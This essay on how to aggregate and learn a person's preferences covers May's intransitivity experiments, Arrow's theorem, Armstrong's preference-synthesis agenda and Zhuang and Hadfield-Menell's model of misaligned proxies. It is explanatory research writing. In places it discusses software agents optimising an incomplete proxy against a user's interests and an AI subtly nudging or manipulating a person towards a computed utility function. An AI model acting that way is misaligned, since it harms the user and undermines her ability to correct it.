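People may not combine their preferences by adding them. The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that they sometimes take a kind of vote among their criteria. Moscati recounts that May described three imaginary marriage partners to 62 college students.

| | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | z |
| Middle | y | z | x |
| Worst | z | x | y |

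The students saw the three partners two at a time and had to choose one from each pair. Someone who picks whoever is better on two of the three criteria will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, and 17 of the 62 students made these choices.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that in many economic situations no utility function can reflect people's preferences even approximately. Other economists replied that he had not let the students say they were indifferent, so some may have answered at random. The direction of the cycles is evidence against this. If all 62 students had answered at random, about eight would have cycled in the direction May predicted and about eight in the other, but all 17 cycles were in the predicted direction. However, the other 45 students didn't cycle, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no utility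 function fits "even to an approximation".

Other experiments mostly found fewer cycles, though they tested somewhat different things. Andreas Papandreou, who presented his work at the same meeting as May in December 1952, had 18 students choose between packages of tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert against two of each. He tested whether choice probabilities were transitive, and could not reject this in at least 704 of 810 cases. But his packages differed in only two respects, and a vote between two criteria can produce a tie but not a cycle. The sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students compare the seriousness of 13 crimes, and repeated the test two months later. He found 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 per cent of the first set did not recur, which he attributed to carelessness. The cycles that did recur involved crimes that the students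 had ranked close together.

*Transitive Mate Preferences* returned to May's subject with a better method, asking people to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. Four models that assume transitive preferences all accounted for the choices better than four that allow cycles. Cycles do appear reliably when researchers design the options to produce them. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used sets of lotteries in which each lottery is more likely than not to pay more than the next, and the last is more likely than not to pay more than the first. For example, suppose three lotteries each pay one of three amounts with equal probability: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Butler and Pogrebna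 found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference over some of their lotteries.

So Mira probably has a stable order over most flats. A cycle is most likely among three flats that are each ahead on different dimensions, with none clearly better overall. Least squares gives the three flats in such a cycle equal utilities and leaves a residual of 1 on each comparison. An adviser who sees such a cycle should ask her how large the differences between the flats are, because a vote among criteria ignores the size of those differences.

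A model can also keep the cyclic part instead of discarding it, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does in a reward model for language models. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, a function giving the strength of preference for any pair splits uniquely into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The reward model represents the transitive part with Bradley–Terry scores and the cyclic part with a component called the General Preference Model. Such a model can predict that one of May's 17 students will choose z over x after choosing x over y and y over z. But it can't supply a utility function for that student, because only the transitive part corresponds to one.

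### Arrow's theorem within one person

May took his idea from the paradox of voting, in which majority decisions form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for combining several people's rankings. Replacing people with dimensions gives the following conditions.

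- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Its result is always an ordering, perhaps with ties.
- If one flat is better than another on every dimension, it ranks higher overall.
- No single dimension decides every comparison in which it isn't tied.
- How two flats compare overall depends only on how the dimensions rank those two.

If there are at least three options, no rule meets all five. The proof is the same whether three voters rank the options or one person ranks them separately by rent, commute and quiet.

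The reasons for accepting Arrow's conditions apply less well to the dimensions of one person's preferences. Arrow allowed only rankings, not strengths of preference, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But Mira can say how many minutes of commuting make up for a point of quiet. The theorem leaves out this information, so it does not apply to a weighted sum that uses her exchange rates. A scale within each dimension would not be enough by itself, because if the units of quiet and commuting were both arbitrary, the sum would be too.

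Arrow's ban on dictators is also harder to justify in Mira's case. A voter who always got her way would wrong the other voters, but dimensions can't be wronged, so it isn't unfair for Mira to always put rent first and use the rest to break ties. Arrow also asked for a rule chosen before anyone's preferences are known, whereas an adviser who already knows Mira's rankings needs to combine only those. The designer of a system meant for any client does need a rule chosen in advance.

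Armstrong's least squares method breaks the last condition because it ranks C above D based on what Mira said about A. This seems acceptable when her comparison with A is evidence about C's value, but not when it only reflects a coding convention.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists now treat Arrow's result as a guide to which assumptions to relax. For one person's preferences, the natural assumption to relax is that only rankings can be used. But if she can rank flats on each dimension and can't say how much of one dimension she would trade for another, the theorem applies again, and no formula for combining the rankings can avoid it.

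### Whether combining needs its own step

Armstrong argues that any approach that defines a person's preferences explicitly also needs a way to combine those that conflict and those that are incomplete, though he doesn't insist on his own formulas. Some critics doubt that combining them needs a separate step. One imagined a program that takes a detailed model of a world that includes Mira and searches for parts that behave approximately as if they had a utility function. The program would return her utility function directly, along with the range of situations in which it fits. Conflicts between her preferences would be places where that function fits poorly, and nobody would have to list her partial preferences first. On this view, the hard problem is deciding where to draw the boundary around her and what it means for whatever is inside it to have preferences.

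This is partly right, since least squares already fits one function to all her comparisons, and so does a Bradley–Terry model trained on recorded choices. But every fit needs a rule for how much each error counts, and that rule settles conflicts just as a separate step would. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones. In the example with five flats, the best fit is then no longer unique. With B at 0, C can be anywhere from −1 to 0, so one of the best fits ties C with D and another ties it with B. The choice between squared and absolute errors therefore affects how C ranks, and nothing Mira said determines which to use.

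One practical reason to keep the step separate is that Mira can inspect it. She can object that her preference for A over C was a whim and should count for less. She could not do that if the preference were one error among millions in a model of her behaviour.

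## Composite preferences and preferences about preferences

When Mira says that her preference for one flat was a whim and should count for less, she is expressing a preference about a preference, which Armstrong calls a meta-preference. A meta-preference is a reason to change the weights of other preferences. Mira's overall preference for flat 1 is higher-level in another sense, because it combines smaller preferences about rent, commute and quiet. If the adviser counts this composite preference alongside its parts, the parts get too much weight.

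### Verdicts composed of smaller preferences

Armstrong illustrates composite preferences with the fire at Notre-Dame, which threatened a relic said to be part of Jesus's cross. Suppose ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10 per cent chance that all ten would die. Armstrong writes down how he would decide whether they should go.

- The relic is not genuine, but it is an important medieval object, and he doesn't want such objects destroyed.
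- Millions of people would probably appreciate it in the future, and many French and religious people would hate to lose it. Both facts matter to him.
- Firefighters accept such risks as part of their job, so he doesn't give them the extra weight he would give innocent victims. But they are probably young, and he cares about the years they could lose.
- He hardly misses historical objects that were lost long ago, so he suspects that status quo bias makes him overvalue this one.
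- He thinks he should treat a 10 per cent chance of ten deaths much like one certain death.

He concludes that they should not go in, though he would change his mind if the risk were lower or the relic more valuable. His suspicion of status quo bias and his rule about risk are meta-preferences, because they concern how he should weigh things rather than what he wants to happen.

Someone else might answer at once that no object is worth a human life, or that something millions have worshipped is easily worth ten. Armstrong would call either answer a simple preference, because the person makes one comparison within one mental model. The same question can therefore produce a simple preference in one person and a composite one in another, and a system that records only "go" or "don't go" can't distinguish the two.

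Armstrong doesn't count his own verdict as a partial preference. Mira's flats show the problem with doing so. Her swing weights gave flat 1 a score of 0.62 and flat 2 a score of 0.42. Suppose a third flat scores 0.70, and the adviser asks her which of the first two she prefers overall. She weighs the same considerations again and answers that flat 1 is better by 0.2. If the adviser treats this answer as a further preference, adding 0.1 to flat 1's score and subtracting 0.1 from flat 2's, flat 1 rises to 0.72 and passes the third flat, even though neither the flats nor her wishes have changed.

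Her verdict is still evidence about its parts. It can help the adviser estimate her weights, and if it differs from the sum of its parts, the adviser may have overlooked a part.

### Trees of objectives

Decision analysts usually arrange composite preferences in a tree, starting from the most general objective. Mira's tree might divide "a good home" into money and daily life, with weights of 0.5 each. Daily life divides into commute (0.6) and quiet (0.4), and quiet divides equally into noise from the street and from the neighbours. Multiplying the weights along the path to a final dimension gives that dimension's overall weight.

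| Dimension | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Commute | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Noise from the street | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Noise from the neighbours | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.1 |

The adviser scores flats only on these four dimensions. The dimensions below "daily life" share its weight, so nothing counts twice. The 0.5 means that going from the worst commute and noise to the best is worth as much to her as going from the highest rent to the lowest.

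Only ends belong in the tree, because including a means would count its benefit twice. Keeney puts means in a separate network, which shows what leads to what. If the relic matters to Armstrong only because people will enjoy it, its survival is a means. If he also cares about medieval objects that nobody will ever see, its survival is an end as well.

Separating ends from means also protects people from their mistaken beliefs. In an example from Armstrong's agenda, someone wants to date a particular person because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The synthesis would record happiness and respect as his preferences, and an AI acting on them would steer him away from that person if he were wrong about that.

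Armstrong compares his method with that of Jacob Falkovich, who used a spreadsheet to look for a life partner. Falkovich divided his goal into subgoals, compared the candidates two at a time on each, and turned the comparisons into numerical rankings. Armstrong calls his own process partly the opposite, because it starts with many comparisons and uses machine learning to group them into something like subgoals. Mira could check a tree of subgoals more easily, but machine learning may find groups she would not have named.

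Armstrong's distrust of his status quo bias does not fit in a tree, because it is not one of the ways the outcomes differ.

### How meta-preferences change weights

People's words and actions often conflict. For example, Mira may say she wants quiet but keep choosing flats above bars. *Learning (meta-)preferences* discusses a design called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person knows the true reward function and wants to maximise it. Since people don't know it, a system built this way could treat either Mira's words or her actions as revealing her true preferences, depending on how it models her rationality. A system could use her own opinion about which to trust.

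An earlier post by Armstrong, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, distinguishes rejecting a preference from having the opposite one. "I want to be thin" supports a preference for thinness, and "I want to be fat" supports the reverse. "I don't want to care about my weight" lowers the weight given to both preferences, though never below zero. If Mira says she doesn't want to care about having a smart address, the adviser should stop giving points for it but shouldn't start giving points for a shabby one.

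The agenda builds this into the synthesis.

1. The system collects meta-preferences with short hypothetical questions, as it does other preferences, and gives each a weight.
2. It puts them in an order in which each refers only to preferences below it.
3. Starting at the top, it combines the meta-preferences at each level and uses the result to raise or lower the weights at the level below.
4. It combines the ordinary preferences, using their adjusted weights.

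A meta-preference doesn't automatically override lower-level preferences. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

### The sorting robot

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for an imaginary robot that sorts rubes (red cubes) and bleggs (blue eggs) from a conveyor belt into bins. Sloppy training has given the robot many preferences that don't quite fit together. Its answers vary with the wording of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation. Armstrong chose the preferences and weights himself because he could not find a real machine-learning system transparent enough to use. The example shows that the calculation is possible, but not that the result would suit a person.

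| Preference | Rube | Blegg | Rube, adjusted | Blegg, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over belt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each square of the belt over the next | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot cares less about bleggs, so most of its blegg weights are 3 lower. Subtracting 3 from the weight for floor over belt would give −1, but weights can't be negative, so the robot has no floor-over-belt preference about bleggs.

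The system first combines the unadjusted preferences by least squares, counting an object on the floor as zero. Comparing the two bins suggests that a rube in the right bin is worth 10, and comparing each bin with the floor suggests 12. The least-squares value is 10.46 for rubes and 8.60 for bleggs.

No preference links bleggs on the belt to bleggs elsewhere, so the system gives each group an average utility of zero. A blegg at the start of the belt therefore has a utility of +2, although the robot has never preferred having a blegg there to having it on the floor. Letting an object leave the room lowers utility by 2 for a blegg and by 4.44 for a rube.

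The robot also has two meta-preferences.

- **Symmetry (weight 1).** Its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. This moves each bin weight 1 closer to its counterpart, so 20 and 17 become 19 and 18. With a weight of 1.5 or more, they would meet at 18.5.
- **Only the bins matter (weight 2).** This lowers the weight of every preference that doesn't involve a bin by 2, which removes both belt preferences.

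Combining the adjusted preferences gives 9.84 for a rube in the right bin and 9.22 for a blegg. A rube now counts for 7 per cent more than a blegg, down from 22 per cent before the adjustment.

#### A preference about the synthesis

The robot's last meta-preference is about the method. It wants the system to reduce each weight by its standard deviation before combining, so that uncertain preferences count for less. This changes the two values to 9 and 8.40. (Standard deviations of 1 for the comparison between bins and 2 for the other two reproduce these figures.)

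Armstrong mixes the two utility functions rather than switching entirely to the new one. The new function gets w, the weight of this meta-preference, and the standard one gets a default weight d. If w and d are equal, a rube is worth 9.42 and a blegg 8.81. If d is much larger than w, the robot's preference about the method has little effect. The robot's preferences don't determine d, so the designer decides how easily the robot can change the method. In this example the choice of d makes little difference, because a rube counts for about 7 per cent more than a blegg under either method.

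The agenda accepts preferences about how the system combines preferences, such as "Simple preferences should get extra weight," but not preferences about the result, such as "The final utility function should be simple."

#### Meta-preferences based on a mistake

Suppose a second robot works in the same room. When asked before the job, the first robot values both robots' sorting equally, but when asked halfway through, it most wants to catch up with the other robot. Armstrong represents this later preference with a smooth minimum. If the robot has a meta-preference for relying on what it will want later, the synthesis uses the second answer, even if the robot wrongly expects both answers to be the same. Armstrong regards this as correcting the robot's ignorance, but it also means people could endorse a principle without knowing how it will affect their other preferences.

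### Small weights with large effects

The meta-preference about bins has a weight of only 2, yet it removes a term whose values range from +2 to −4.44. Armstrong concedes that this may look surprising, but explains that meta-preferences act on weights, and the belt preferences have weights of only 2 and 1. Their utilities are larger because several steps along the belt add up. On a belt of 100 squares, each step would still have a weight of 1, so the same meta-preference would remove a term spanning about 100 points.

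This is defensible if the robot really thinks the belt shouldn't matter. But subtracting the same amount from each weight makes the result depend on how finely the system divides the preferences. Suppose Mira's liking for good furnishings has a total weight of 10, and her preference not to be influenced by furnishings has a weight of 1. If the system stores the liking as one preference, its weight falls to 9. If the system stores it as ten preferences of weight 1, about curtains, taps and so on, all ten fall to 0.

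Reducing each weight by 10 per cent would avoid this, because the total would be 9 either way. The drawback is that no preference would disappear completely unless she asked for a 100 per cent reduction. Armstrong was less sure that a meta-preference should be able to erase preferences about what kind of person to be, since such preferences may be key parts of someone's identity even if she disapproves of them.

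The weights of meta-preferences are also hard to measure. A reader of *Full toy model for preference learning* doubted that survey answers are a good basis even for ordinary weights, because people don't notice some of their difficulties with surveys, such as keeping to one scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others. The adviser can at least ask Mira how much rent she would trade for quiet, but it is unclear what question would show whether her wish to ignore her whims has a weight of 1 or 2. That difference can matter. For the robot, a symmetry weight of 2 instead of 1 would make rubes and bleggs count equally.

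### Whether to trust meta-preferences

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if put into practice. It adds that extra steps of meta-reasoning make an untrusted AI even harder to trust. It accepts that Armstrong's scheme needs such a step, because the scheme relies on many isolated answers instead of a model of the whole person that could make them consistent. But it argues that people are not reliable enough about principles for combining preferences to make up for the missing model.

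Another reader pointed out that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may prevent some disasters, but it lets the designer decide whose meta-preferences are terrible. Armstrong acknowledges this in the agenda and asks designers either to adjust their choices to the person's views about the synthesis or to admit that they are overriding those views.

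The same reader asked whether the system would have to learn how to do philosophy to respect the wishes of someone who wants to work out his values that way. Armstrong expected his system to produce something that such a person would find untidy and partly ad hoc but could see the point of, and he considers that adequate.

Armstrong prefers an untidy result because he fears giving meta-preferences too much power. He told the Future of Life Institute that reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences all agree, is too easy to reach, since someone with no preferences is already in it. He also imagined a version of himself who wants to become more compassionate, does so, and then wants the same again. After enough rounds, this person values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes the humans because they damage mountains.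 Each version approves of the next, but the last one would horrify the original Armstrong.

This supports limiting how far meta-preferences can move someone from her starting point, but doesn't determine what the limit should be. Armstrong's *Ultra-simplified research agenda* (November 2019) says that one still has to deal "somehow" with meta-preferences.

### Frankfurt's second-order desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of preferences about preferences. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt argues that having second-order volitions is what makes someone a person.

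His example of the difference is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. Armstrong's procedure could handle this badly if "I want to want the drug" raised the weight of wanting the drug, because the utility function would then start to favour giving it to him. A system would have to find out separately which preferences he wants to have and which he wants it to act on.

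Frankfurt also describes an addict who hates his addiction. The addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he identifies with the second desire, so the craving is in a sense no longer his own, even when he acts on it. Suppose the craving has a weight of 10, the desire to abstain 5 and the addict's rejection of the craving 3. Armstrong's procedure lowers the craving's weight to 7, which still exceeds the 5 for abstaining, so the utility function favours the drug. An assistant guided by Frankfurt's account would presumably help him abstain.

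Gary Watson objected in 1975 that Frankfurt's second-order desires are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should represent the whole person. If each one needs support from a desire one level higher, the series never ends. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit himself decisively, which makes further levels irrelevant. Armstrong avoids the problem by giving higher-level preferences weights but no special authority, but this means that a strong enough craving can outweigh all of an addict's preferences about that craving.

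### Preferences that refer to themselves

Some meta-preferences do not fit into any order. The agenda mentions "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which is itself simple, so it reduces its own weight. "I want a simple moral system" could reinforce itself because it is also simple.

Preferences can also refer to each other. Suppose Mira wants to choose by instinct and also wants to be methodical, and each preference includes a wish to disregard the other. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong excludes direct self-reference and handles such circles by averaging the weights that result from every possible ordering of the preferences. In each ordering, a preference can change only the weights of those after it. Suppose instinct has a weight of 3 and method a weight of 2, and each lowers the other by its own current weight, to a minimum of zero. Starting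 with instinct gives weights of 3 for instinct and 0 for method, while starting with method gives 1 and 2. The averages are 2 for instinct and 1 for method.

A commenter suggested adjusting all the weights together, over and over, and taking the value on which they settle.

| Starting weights (instinct, method) | Average over orders | Repeated adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Alternates between 2, 2 and 0, 0 |

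With unequal weights, repeated adjustment removes the weaker preference entirely, while averaging keeps some of it. With equal weights, repeated adjustment never settles. The commenter saw this as a possible way to handle contradictions, because the system can detect the failure to settle and, for example, ask Mira. Averaging always gives an answer, as Armstrong wants, but it hides the conflict.

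#### Rejecting whatever the machine assigns

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he expects many people to reject or want to change any synthesis of their preferences that a machine assigns them, largely because a machine assigned it. This reaction worries him more than logical puzzles do. He considers it a perfectly fine meta-preference but has no way of including it in the synthesis. He compares it to a Gödel statement, which refers to the system that contains it in a way the system can't handle, because the best synthesis for such a person is always one that nobody used.

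*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggests that if someone would object equally to every result, the system might as well ignore the objection. An equal penalty on every utility function leaves their order unchanged, so this works for choosing between them. But it doesn't work for deciding whether to assign a person a utility function at all, because the penalty applies only if one is assigned. If Mira would rather choose badly than have a machine choose for her, giving her the best available utility function doesn't meet her objection.

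The same post also considers the opposite wish, to agree with the utility function that the system computes. Suppose Mira is equally likely to come to love city life or to hate it, and the system gives city life a weight halfway between. She will disagree with that weight either way. A system that tried to satisfy her wish for agreement would have a reason to manipulate her into feeling lukewarm about city life.

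The agenda suggests having the person help construct the utility function so that she is more willing to accept the result, and adds that if designers were confident the function was safe, they might even want the AI to nudge her subtly towards it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people make their own changes and learn from them, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more. Letting Mira make her own changes respects her objection, which the nudge only stops her from expressing, but her agreement would not prove that the result was right.

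## Missing dimensions and unfamiliar situations

Mira could approve every term in her utility function and still end up in a bad flat if the function leaves out something she never mentioned. Bond, Carlson and Keeney found that people often forget objectives that matter to them, so her list is probably incomplete. A missing objective may do little harm when an adviser is choosing between two flats, but it matters more when software searches thousands of flats for the highest score.

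### An agent that doesn't know about damp

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a machine. The world has L dimensions that matter to her, and her utility rises whenever one of them improves. She can describe only J of them to the machine, where J is smaller than L. The machine maximises a proxy utility function that depends only on those J dimensions.

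A resource constraint stops the machine from improving everything at once. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every dimension. Each dimension also has a minimum value.

Suppose Mira has decided to pay 900 euros in rent. At that price she can find any combination of scores for short commute, quiet and dryness that adds up to at most 12, with no score below 0. Her utility is the sum of the square roots of the three scores, so each extra point on a score adds less than the one before. She tells a software agent that she wants a short commute and quiet. She doesn't mention dryness because her present room is dry and she has never thought about damp.

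| | Short commute | Quiet | Dryness | Agent's score | Mira's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present room | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| After some searching | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| After more searching | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| Highest score | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The agent's score rises all the way down the table. Mira's utility rises with it at first, then falls below where it started.

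Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a state, every omitted dimension is at its minimum. If dryness were above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by trading a little dryness for a little more quiet, so it would not have settled yet. The agent picks the dampest flat only because damp makes a quiet, central flat affordable at 900 euros.

A human estate agent might steer Mira towards a damp flat to earn a commission. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that software has no such interests, but that its goals can still conflict with the user's because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

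In this example, misjudging a weight does much less damage than leaving a dimension out. If the agent gave dryness half its proper weight, it would choose a flat with 5.33 for commute, 5.33 for quiet and 1.33 for dryness. Mira's utility would be 5.77, still higher than in her present room.

### How bad it can get

Reaching the floor need not be a disaster. If building regulations guaranteed every flat a dryness of at least 3, the agent would end with scores of 4.5, 4.5 and 3, and Mira's utility would be 5.97. The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit.

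- For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, if the machine pushes any dimension far enough, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted dimension has a sufficiently low floor.

If the compactness condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that the machine will eventually push the person's utility below that level. If the condition fails, the machine can raise at least one incomplete proxy as far as possible while her utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

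The condition fails if Mira's utility is the sum of her three scores. Every flat at the market's limit would then be worth 12 to her, so she would lose nothing by exchanging dryness for quiet. The theorem requires trade-offs that get worse the further they go, because of diminishing returns or rising costs. This seems realistic for most things people care about. Thurstone's formula for hats and shoes also had diminishing returns.

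The other assumptions are more restrictive. A flat can only be so damp, so Mira's loss has a limit even if the agent finds her the worst flat in the city. The theorem also assumes that giving up dryness always makes room for more of something on the list, but if thick walls keep out both noise and damp, a search for quiet will bring her some dryness too. Finally, the theorem applies to a search that continues to the end, and an adviser who shows her four flats on Saturday may never get past the second row of the table.

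Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Total utility is the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the squares of these scores can't exceed 100. Scoring 5 on each dimension gives a total of 20, but maximising any two equally and letting the others fall to zero gives only about 14. The numbers are invented, so the example shows how ignoring some dimensions can lower total utility, but not how much harm any real recommender has done.

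### Remedies that depend on noticing

One remedy is to forbid the machine to change anything that isn't on its list. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain for the person. For Mira, though, dryness would have to stay at 8, which leaves 4 points for commute and quiet. Her current room already has those 4 points, so the agent could do nothing for her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a machine from affecting a large set of dimensions that nobody has named.

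Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the machine off. This comes with no guarantee if the machine might give up a lot of dryness for a tiny gain in quiet, and the safest policy is then to switch it off at once. The paper therefore assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it worsens an omitted dimension only as much as it must to improve a listed one.

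If the machine is efficient, the person should list the dimensions with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility she gains per unit of the resource. In Mira's present room, another point of commute or quiet adds about 0.35 to her utility and another point of dryness adds only 0.18, so she can safely leave dryness out for now. When all three scores reach 4, an extra point on any of them adds 0.25, so she should stop the agent or change the list. The machine must also work slowly enough for her to react, and it must not make it harder for her to change its instructions.

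The two remedies can be combined. At each step, the machine gives up some of the least sensitive dimension to improve the most sensitive one and holds the rest constant. For Mira, it might first lower dryness from 8 to 5 to raise quiet from 2 to 5, leaving her commute at 2, and then improve her commute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method converges to the best possible state if the assumptions of both remedies hold.

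In all of this, the person knows her utility function but cannot communicate it in full. Mira's problem is different because she never thought of damp. She would probably notice a black patch on the bedroom wall during a viewing and could then add damp to her list, but she would not notice asbestos. An adviser can help by showing her the highest-scoring flats and asking what is wrong with them, because those flats are the most likely to be bad on a dimension she left out.

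### Concepts that come apart

A complete list can also fail if its terms no longer clearly apply to the options. In Armstrong's agenda, each concept has a web of connotations, which are other concepts that usually occur with it. People who want "natural" products usually assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. In ordinary shops, it hardly matters which of these properties they care about. But when a laboratory makes a product that is healthy and non-polluting but not traditional, their preference for "natural" products no longer determines whether they would want it. Armstrong suggests using the connotations instead, because they extend to new situations better than "natural" does.

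*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of breakdown "model splintering". Its example is death, which people used to define as the heart stopping. The definition worked because a stopped heart also meant the person would never wake up and the brain would decay. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart hearts, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues argue that all human concepts outside mathematics are collections of correlated features, so any of them could splinter.

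This happens to "quiet" when Mira considers the houseboat someone offered her. Her scores for flats measured noise from streets and neighbours, and a high score also meant that she could sleep with the window open. The houseboat has no neighbours, but its pump starts at three in the morning and its hull knocks against the quay. It might score 9 for quiet on the adviser's measure and still keep her awake, so undisturbed sleep is a better dimension for comparing it with a flat.

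Sometimes a concept has more than one reasonable successor. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which once meant how hot or cold things felt. Its successors include the quantity physicists measure and the sensation. The old usage doesn't determine which of these a person's preference for warm rooms was about, though in this case it is easy to ask her.

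### The robot and the purple cubes

Armstrong's robot for sorting rubes (red cubes) and bleggs (blue eggs) also encounters purple cubes and purple eggs, which fit neither description. *Full toy model for preference learning* gives three ways to extend the function to them.

- **Ignoring them.** The robot's goals stay as they were. This needs a sharp boundary, so a rube that fades by one shade could suddenly lose all its value.
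- **Partial credit.** The robot treats a purple cube as part of a rube and scales the reward accordingly. If a purple cube counts as half a rube, two of them are worth more than one blegg (9.84 against 9.22, with the adjusted values from before), so a robot short of time would let the blegg go.
- **More bins.** The room has four bins, and the robot has used only two. It could put purple cubes in the second and purple eggs in the third, so that the bins run from most like a rube to most like a blegg. This makes sense if the purpose was to sort objects by resemblance. If the factory only wanted red cubes, the extra bins are useless.

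All three extensions assign the same values to every rube and blegg, so the robot's existing preferences don't determine which extension to use. Armstrong leaves the choice to the way machine learning extends concepts, to the designer's defaults or to the robot's meta-preferences. Ignoring new objects seems the best default when sorting them wrongly would do harm, but it isn't neutral if leaving them alone also does harm. For the houseboat, Mira's adviser could say that it falls outside what she has told him, score it as an inferior flat, or ask her a new set of questions. Asking takes ten minutes and is clearly best, but a system that must decide thousands of such cases can't ask about all of them.

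A purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, is harder still to classify. Its colour is exactly halfway between red and blue, and its shape is nearly round but has sharp edges. The robot relies mainly on colour and then on edges, perhaps because it has sensitive fingers, so it classes the object as closer to a rube. Another robot with the same preferences about rubes and bleggs could class it as closer to a blegg.

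Finally, objects appear that change shape, float, glow or are alive. The robot can press a button to stop them from coming. If it cares only about putting rubes and bleggs in bins, it gains nothing by pressing the button, because it can ignore the strange objects. But in the example, the robot crushes anything on a square it enters. If one of the living objects crawled onto the floor, the robot would have no reason to go around it, which is again the problem of the omitted dimension.

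The button does have a value if the utility function still includes the robot's odd preferences about the conveyor belt. Suppose an object is half rube and half blegg. By the robot's original values, letting it leave the room could lower utility by 3.22, and putting it in the wrong bin could lower it by 4.30 or 5.23. A cautious robot would therefore give up as much as 3.22 to avoid the object, nearly a third of the value of a correctly sorted rube. The belt preferences rarely mattered while the robot could pick everything up, and one of its own meta-preferences rejected them, yet they determine what it does about the strange objects. A term that nobody has checked, because it makes almost no difference in ordinary cases, can decide what the robot does in an unfamiliar one.

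### Conscious experience

In the comments on the agenda, a reader objected to Armstrong's claim that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to all situations. The reader values positive conscious experiences but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one, which seemed to them a very hard philosophical problem. People seem to approach such problems by doing philosophy, so the reader suggested working out what that involves and then teaching it to an AI.

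Armstrong replied that the problem belongs to an earlier stage of the agenda, symbol grounding, which connects the symbols in a person's mind to things in the world. He agreed that standard machine learning cannot do this adequately yet.

Moving the problem to another stage doesn't make it easier. The agenda would ground "conscious" through its connotations, such as having a brain, reacting to injury and talking about feelings. This can work for "natural", because a person can decide that health and pollution were all she ever cared about. But someone who cares about conscious experience usually thinks there is a further fact about whether the system feels anything, and that brains and speech are only evidence of it. Choosing the most convenient connotations could then give her something she doesn't want. The reader's proposal doesn't solve this either, because nobody knows how to specify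 what philosophers do, but it describes the difficulty more accurately.

### Tests on new situations

A utility function can fit all of a person's past choices and still fail in new circumstances. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) points out that two reward functions may produce identical behaviour in the environment where a system learned them and different behaviour elsewhere. For example, the concern for fuel consumption wrongly attributed to the simulated driver in Shanghai could lead a system to choose a slower route for her on a different road network.

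They recommend keeping a range of candidate reward functions that is likely to include the true one. Suppose Alice says that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought the cheapest. She has four flights to choose from, ranging from 1 dollar and nine hours to 9 dollars and one hour. Her assistant should treat every exchange rate between money and time as possible, from caring only about price to caring only about time. Each flight is best at some rate in that range, so the assistant should ask her before it books. However, a wide range gives the assistant less guidance about what to do.

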